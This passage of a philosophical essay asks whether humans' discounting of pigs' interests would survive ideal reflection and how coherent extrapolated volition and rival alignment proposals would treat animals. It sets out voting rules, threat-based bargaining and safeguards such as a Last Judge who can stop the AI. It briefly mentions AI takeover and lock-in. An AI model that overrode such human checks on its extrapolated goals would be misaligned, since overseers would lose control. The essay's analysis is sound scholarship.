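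The origin of the capacity factor matters less, because Nora would correct her beliefs about pigs' minds wherever she got them. The result depends on what is true of pigs and which abilities she thinks are relevant. She might decide that the ability to plan makes a longer life more valuable but doesn't make a broken leg hurt more. She would then have two different weights, one for death that includes the capacity factor and one for pain that doesn't. The cooperation account is relevant to this choice, since Nora may care about planning and language partly because a cooperative partner needs them.

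The factors may also affect each other. If Nora's love of pork has distorted her judgment of pigs' minds, removing convenience might also raise the capacity factor, say from 0.5 to 0.7. Her *w* would then be 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 instead of 0.2.

There is very little evidence about the size of any factor. Since hardly anyone in Spain eats monkeys, the snowfall experiment there gives a rough estimate for membership alone, about 0.2. A factor of 0.2 would keep the discount at 80 percent even if reflection removed the other two factors. But the Spanish adults had not reflected for long either, so their answers may be weak evidence of what they would conclude after more reflection.

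### What history suggests about the endpoint

Many societies have extended moral concern to more people over the past few centuries, and more recently to some animals. Singer opens *The Expanding Circle* with a passage by the nineteenth-century historian W. E. H. Lecky, who described concern spreading from the family to the nation, then to all humanity, and finally to animals. This expansion might be a slow version of ideal reflection, but it would not necessarily end with equal consideration for every creature that can suffer.

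Michael Huemer uses a similar trend to argue for moral realism. Societies with very different traditions have converged on liberal values, and Huemer thinks the best explanation is that people have come to recognize these values as correct. Cofnas offers another explanation. Many people benefit from liberal values and so have selfish reasons to support them. Societies also become better at suppressing violence as they grow richer, and people who feel safe find it easier to empathize with others. Cofnas concludes that the convergence by itself supports neither realism nor its denial.

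Self-interest is a poor explanation of concern for animals. Workers and women gained from the reforms they campaigned for, but people who campaign for hens don't benefit themselves. Empathy and reasoning must therefore explain more of the change in attitudes toward animals than of the change in attitudes toward humans. That makes the change in attitudes toward animals somewhat better evidence about what people would value on reflection. The weaker role of self-interest may also be why attitudes toward animals have changed less.

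A trend in people's values can help predict what they would value after ideal reflection, even if the trend has nothing to do with moral truth. Wealth and safety give people some of what ideal reflection requires, such as education and time to think. If concern for animals grows because people know more and are less afraid, more knowledge and security might increase it further. The trend might be weaker evidence of what reflection would produce if concern grows because films of suffering animals have become more common.

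Societies also influence one another, so similar laws in a hundred countries can't be counted as independent results. Cofnas stresses that power often determines which norms prevail, and powerful countries can spread their moral ideas along with their trade and armies. Singer, in the 2011 preface, hoped that instant communication might speed up moral progress by exposing people to outside ideas. But that exposure would also make agreement between countries weaker evidence that each had reasoned its way to the same conclusion.

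Concern for animals hasn't always grown over time. Lecky's account of a steadily growing circle of moral concern leaves out peoples such as the Cree, who already recognized duties to animals. It also fits what people now say about farm animals better than how they treat them.

Past changes have also affected some parts of the preference more than others. People in rich countries have accepted limits on cruelty and now know more about what animals can feel, which suggests that the convenience and capacity factors can change. Hardly any society has asked its members to save two pigs before one person, so history provides little evidence about whether the membership factor would survive reflection.

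## How a procedure for extrapolating human values would treat the preference

History shows only what people have come to value so far. Some AI researchers have proposed having a very advanced AI work out what people would value after ideal reflection and then act on the answer. The best-known such proposal is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which Eliezer Yudkowsky described in 2004. Nobody has carried it out. Anyone who tried would have to decide whose values to include, how to combine them and when to treat the answer as final, and each decision could affect how much animals count.

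### From one man's wish to humanity's

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) starts with a man called Fred who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, when it is actually in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but his *volition* is box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

The full procedure begins with everyone now alive. The AI models each person's mind in enough detail to predict how it would change if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the person they wish to be, and had "grown up farther together" with everyone else. The AI makes these changes only to the models, not to the actual people.

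The third of these improvements matters most for a bias. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is doing it to protect others, when he really hates Steve. Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan, so the AI wouldn't count it as part of his volition. Because of the fourth improvement, the AI also predicts how people would influence one another, instead of modeling each of them alone.

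The AI then looks for agreement among the improved models, giving strong and consistent wishes more weight than weak or confused ones. A mild, muddled preference held by 60 percent of people might therefore lose to a firm, clear one held by 10 percent. Yudkowsky also thought it should take less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Where wishes vary widely, the AI leaves the options open for people to decide later. If there is no agreement at all, the attempt should fail safely, since an AI that forced an answer would no longer be finding out what humanity wants.

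Yudkowsky saw this procedure as a starting point. He would first ask people's extrapolated selves what procedure they would prefer, and they could replace the original entirely.

Nora, who eats pork and gives a pig's interest a tenth of the weight of a human's, would probably come to give it more weight early in the process. The AI would correct her beliefs about pigs' minds, and it would ignore the influence of her taste for pork if she didn't want that to shape her opinion of pigs. Her loyalty to humans would disappear, as Fred's hatred did, only if she wished she didn't have it. Yudkowsky listed keeping chimpanzees in cages among the normal practices that people might one day regard as they now regard slavery.

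### Why only humans have a vote

In the 2004 proposal, the extrapolated majority could choose to "extend citizenship to chimpanzees on the next round", but chimpanzees have no say in the first. Yudkowsky's later account, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, gives three reasons for leaving out other mammals:

- Including them could be a mistake that is hard to reverse. If it is right to include them, people's extrapolated selves will work that out and do it.
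- Extrapolated animals might have very strange wishes. They might outvote humans and choose a world in which they rule over other, suffering animals.
- Not everyone cares about animals. To avoid a fight over who controls the AI, each living person gets a share of influence, and people who care about animals can spend theirs on protecting them.

Arbital supports the third reason by pointing out that other mammals aren't sponsoring the project and won't get angry at being left out. According to the cooperation account, people originally left animals out of morality for much the same reason. But babies and uncontacted tribes can't object either, and they do get a vote. Arbital includes them because ignoring powerless living people would be unkind, they will live in the resulting future, their relatives might take offense, and "everyone alive" is a simple rule. Pigs may live in that future too,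 and ignoring them may also be unkind. The case for treating babies and pigs differently therefore depends heavily on where most people already draw the line.

The procedure could still protect beings that have no vote, just as the law protects children, who can't vote in elections. But a pig's interests would affect the result only as much as extrapolated humans cared about them, so any discount on those interests that survived reflection would become part of the AI's goals.

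This matters especially if the discount comes from tribalism. Yudkowsky expects hatred between human groups to cancel out, with Israelis' hatred of Palestinians offsetting Palestinians' hatred of Israelis, while the wishes of people like Gandhi, who loved everyone, add up. Favoritism toward humans wouldn't cancel in this way, because all the voters are human and no pigs' wishes would offset theirs. If that favoritism evolved and people still endorsed it on reflection, nearly every model would contain it.

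A learned discount would vary more. Some Jain and Cree voters might oppose parts of it, but most people live in societies that farm and eat animals, so a majority could still support it.

### Moret's proposal to include animals

In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, Moret (2023) proposes extrapolating the wishes of every being that can feel, including wild animals and any digital minds that people create. New beings would be included only once they existed, because an AI that counted them in advance might create vast numbers of minds with easily satisfied wishes and devote itself to satisfying them.

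Moret compares CEV with two proposals that almost everyone would reject. One would extrapolate only the wishes of the chief executive whose company builds the AI, and the other only those of men. Men might well decide on reflection to give women's interests equal weight, but few people would think it fair to make women depend on that. Moret argues that animals have even more to fear from a procedure that extrapolates only human values, because people have already made them suffer enormously in factory farms for the small benefit of eating food whose taste they prefer. A civilization that spread through space with the same attitude could cause far more suffering, for instance by stocking other planets with wildlife or running simulations full of minds in pain.

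The comparison with women is powerful but inexact. A procedure that excluded women would lose their arguments about how to run the world as well as their votes, whereas pigs have interests but, as far as anyone knows, no opinions about government. To give a pig a say, the AI would have to model a pig that understood its situation and could weigh alternatives. It's hard to know what such a pig would want, or whether it would still represent ordinary pigs.

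Yudkowsky raises a similar problem about babies. Nothing in the mind of a six-month-old aims at becoming an adult, so extrapolating a baby's own wishes might produce a kind of super-infant instead. Moret replies that ordinary humans also lack the ability to work out what they would want under ideal conditions, and that every sentient being at least wants to avoid suffering. The pig's vote on pain is therefore fairly easy to predict, but its votes on most other things are not.

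Critics also worry about what animals would vote for. Predators might favor violence, and a reader of Moret's proposal suggested that ants or dust mites could take over by sheer numbers. Moret answers that the AI would follow what ants would want after reflection, rather than what they want now, and would do so in whatever way best fitted everyone else's wishes. The animals that predators eat would also have votes, and would presumably oppose predation very strongly.

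Another objection is that including animals assumes an answer to the question people were supposed to reflect on. If every pig's wishes counted as much as a person's, the procedure would in effect set *w*, the weight of a pig's interest, at 1 before anyone had thought about it. Moret can reply that leaving pigs out isn't neutral either. Designers have to decide whose wishes count before the AI can extrapolate anything, and Moret thinks they should include any being with a real chance of being sentient, since excluding it might do serious harm. But that risk is mainly a reason to protect the being. In a reply to readers, Moret accepts that caring about animals and including them directly need separate arguments.

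The best argument for giving only humans a vote is that this is easier to correct, because humans could add animals later, whereas animals that already had votes might block any attempt to remove them. But this helps pigs only if humans do add them, and humans might not if they still discount animals' interests. Moret also doubts that including animals would be wise in practice. A faulty version of the procedure that includes animals could be worse than ordinary CEV if it created many digital minds but failed to detect their pain, and people who wanted a human-only vote might fight back in ways that left animals worse off.

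### How the rule for agreement changes the result

An AI that acts only where people agree would treat evolved and learned discounts on animals' interests differently. Suppose that after reflection everyone still multiplies a pig's interest by 0.8 (an invented figure) because of an evolved loyalty to humans, and that most people discount it further because of something they learned.

| Share of people | Evolved factor | Learned factor | Weight of a pig's interest (*w*) |
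|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| 30% | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |

Everyone agrees on a discount of at least 20 percent, which is the evolved part. If the AI required complete agreement before discounting a pig's interests any further, the learned part would have no effect. Majority rule would set *w* at 0.2, a discount of 80 percent, because most people hold the learned part too. Averaging would give 0.32, a discount of 68 percent. The evolved discount would therefore survive under all three rules if people didn't disown it, but would vanish under all three if everyone came to see it as a bias.

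A fourth possibility is to let people concentrate their influence on what they care about most, as in the "parliamentary model" that the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed for settling disagreements between moral theories. Arbital argues that vegans would then not need to seize control of the AI. Once the AI had made everyone rich, few people would gain much by hurting animals, so even a small minority that strongly objected should be able to prevent the harm.

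People could come to agree on sparing an animal without changing how much they discount its interests. Suppose that a pig would lose 10 by dying and people would lose 5 by sparing it. If people simply compared the losses, multiplying the pig's by *w*, only those whose *w* is at least 0.5 would spare it, so 90 percent of the people in the table would kill it. If an AI could make perfect bacon without pigs, people's loss might fall to 0.5, and everyone with a *w* above 0.05, which includes everyone in the table, would spare the pig.

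But some people may want the animals themselves. *Animal welfare concerns are dominated by post-ASI futures*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that some people's extrapolated selves would want to keep parts of the Earth wild, or to live forever as farmers with real, unmodified animals. Imitation bacon wouldn't satisfy them. The essay also discusses Arbital's use of pizza toppings as an example of something an AI should leave to individuals. To someone who gives pigs no weight, whether to have ham is that kind of choice. If an AI leaves matters open where people disagree, the decision therefore falls to humans, who already have power over pigs. According to the essay, though, most people would probably give up the suffering part of what they wanted in exchange for something they valued more.

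A parliament could also reward threats. Suppose that if negotiations fail, a person picked at random gets to decide everything. Suppose also that 1 percent of people truly want to create a hell for everyone else, and that this hell is 100 times as bad as the others' heaven is good. For everyone else, the expected value of failure is

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

The other 99 percent would do better to accept a future worth nothing to them, so the 1 percent could demand nearly everything. Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with noticing this problem and added a warning about it to Arbital's page in 2023. People who wanted animals to suffer could make similar demands of those who care about animals.

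### What people are asked first

Nora's opinion of pigs might depend on whether she read a farmer's memoir before or after visiting an animal sanctuary. An AI could simulate her reflection with such experiences in many different orders and compare the results. If her *w* ranged from 0.1 to 1, the AI would treat her wishes about pigs as unsettled and give them little force. If it came out near 0.3 every time, the AI would treat that as what she wants.

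An evolved discount should do better on this test than a learned one, which might disappear in some orders and not in others, because Nora would bring the same evolved disposition to every version. But a learned discount also has an advantage, because she acquired it before the procedure begins. Yudkowsky writes that an extrapolation has to "climb the mountain of your volition from the foothills of your current self". Nora has spent decades eating pork among people who think little of pigs, and the AI has to start from there.

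The order of the questions also matters. In Yudkowsky's version, the AI asks whether Fred wants a particular desire to count as part of his volition before it asks what sort of AI he wants. If it asked Nora today whether her loyalty to humans should count, she would probably say yes. She might say no after a year of learning about pigs and the history of tribalism. The AI could ask each wiser version of her again, but that wouldn't help if her first answer had already ruled out the thoughts that would have changed her mind. In that case, the procedure would protect any discount she now endorses, whatever its origin.

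Growing up "farther together" could weaken or strengthen the preference for humans. The modeled people would hear from the best defenders of animals, with more time to listen than most people ever have. They would also hear from one another, and most of them would start out putting humans first.

### Decisions that can't be undone

Yudkowsky wanted to avoid permanent steps at the start, but a vote could still lead to one. In one of his examples, 80 percent of people remain selfish after extrapolation. They might let anyone with enough computing power create conscious beings and torture them, since this would harm none of the voters. They might also rewrite the procedure to include only themselves. Yudkowsky calls this "a real possibility" and suggests that a single person, the Last Judge, might review the outcome and approve it or stop the AI.

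Arbital describes a more elaborate safeguard, in which the extrapolated selves of the people who contributed to the project would vote on the result. If they rejected it, the AI would try again after removing any part of people's motives that would ignore the welfare of others if it had unchecked power. Someone would again have to decide, before the reflection is over, whether "others" includes pigs. If it does, this filter would remove much of what people now want to do with pigs, since humans already have nearly unchecked power over them. If it means only other humans, the filter would do nothing for pigs.

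People might also lock in their values without any such procedure. Forethought's *AGI and lock-in* argues that artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities at least as broad as a human's) would make it possible to perfectly preserve detailed values far into the future. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill estimates that the range of how good or bad the future could be will narrow by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover.

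An early, permanent decision to fix today's values would do more to preserve the discount if it is learned than if it evolved. Children who grow up with different food and different laws may learn to think differently about pigs, so a learned discount might shrink within a few generations if people stayed free to change. Fixing today's values would make it last as long as an evolved discount that resists change, which would persist for a long time with or without such a decision.

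Technology could also make evolved attitudes easier to change. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* predicts that people will probably be able to choose exactly which beliefs and preferences they have. Nora could then delete an evolved loyalty to humans as easily as a learned one, or make either permanent. The result would depend on what she thought of the loyalty when she chose, and hardly at all on where it came from.

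### Would people agree at all?

In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) reject the picture of disagreement behind CEV. They cite Yudkowsky for the idea that people disagree because they misunderstand a deeper goal that their better selves would share. They reply that societies contain conflicts that argument cannot resolve, and that people live together anyway by managing these conflicts through means such as laws and shared norms. Trying to align everyone may do more harm than good if it means one group imposes its values on the rest.

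The warning is fair, but CEV depends less on agreement than the criticism implies. Yudkowsky allowed that humanity might want nothing coherent. Sarma (2017), in *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, adds that people can keep their differences if there is enough for everyone. Two people who each want an apple have no conflict if there are two apples. The point doesn't apply when one person wants to eat a pig and another wants the pig to live, because they want different things for the same animal.

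The alternative that Leibo and colleagues prefer, managing conflict, also has a gap, because it helps those who can start a conflict, and pigs depend on humans to do that for them. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, want AI to support "human and ecological flourishing" while letting people and communities choose their own values, and they warn against paternalism. Local choice would protect animals in a community of vegetarians, but in a community of pig farmers it could preserve a learned discount on animals' interests that a worldwide vote might have rejected.

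The most detailed recent case against expecting people to agree after reflection is Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse. They compare reflection to walking. People who start at the same spot and walk in different directions are still close together after 10 meters, but they may be far apart after 100 miles. They argue that people today agree about a lot partly because they have hardly begun to reflect. If values depend on people's attitudes, there is also no single correct way to reflect, so people who use different methods could reach different conclusions.

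MacAskill and Moorhouse ask whether people would agree closely enough to create a nearly ideal future, a much stricter standard than agreeing that humans come first. Two people could disagree about almost everything else and still both set *w* below 1. Their argument therefore gives more reason to doubt that people would agree on a particular discount, even a discount of zero, than to doubt that most would keep some discount.

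MacAskill and Moorhouse also point out that people may refuse to reflect freely. Politicians choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to carry it out, not whether it is wrong. Similarly, people might ask a superintelligent AI to reason from fixed assumptions. MacAskill and Moorhouse's examples include an overwhelming concern for biological humans. CEV might not prevent this, since Yudkowsky wanted the AI to extrapolate people's wishes in the way people want.

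MacAskill and Moorhouse think past moral progress gives only limited grounds for optimism, since chickens can't campaign for themselves as mistreated people did. They put more hope in trade between people with different values. Someone who cares about animals could pay a shop to sell meat substitutes more cheaply, and far larger bargains may be possible in a richer world. But someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat them unless paid. If people could enforce bargains and prevent such threats, a minority who care about animals might be able to buy them substantial protection, even if the majority still puts humans first.
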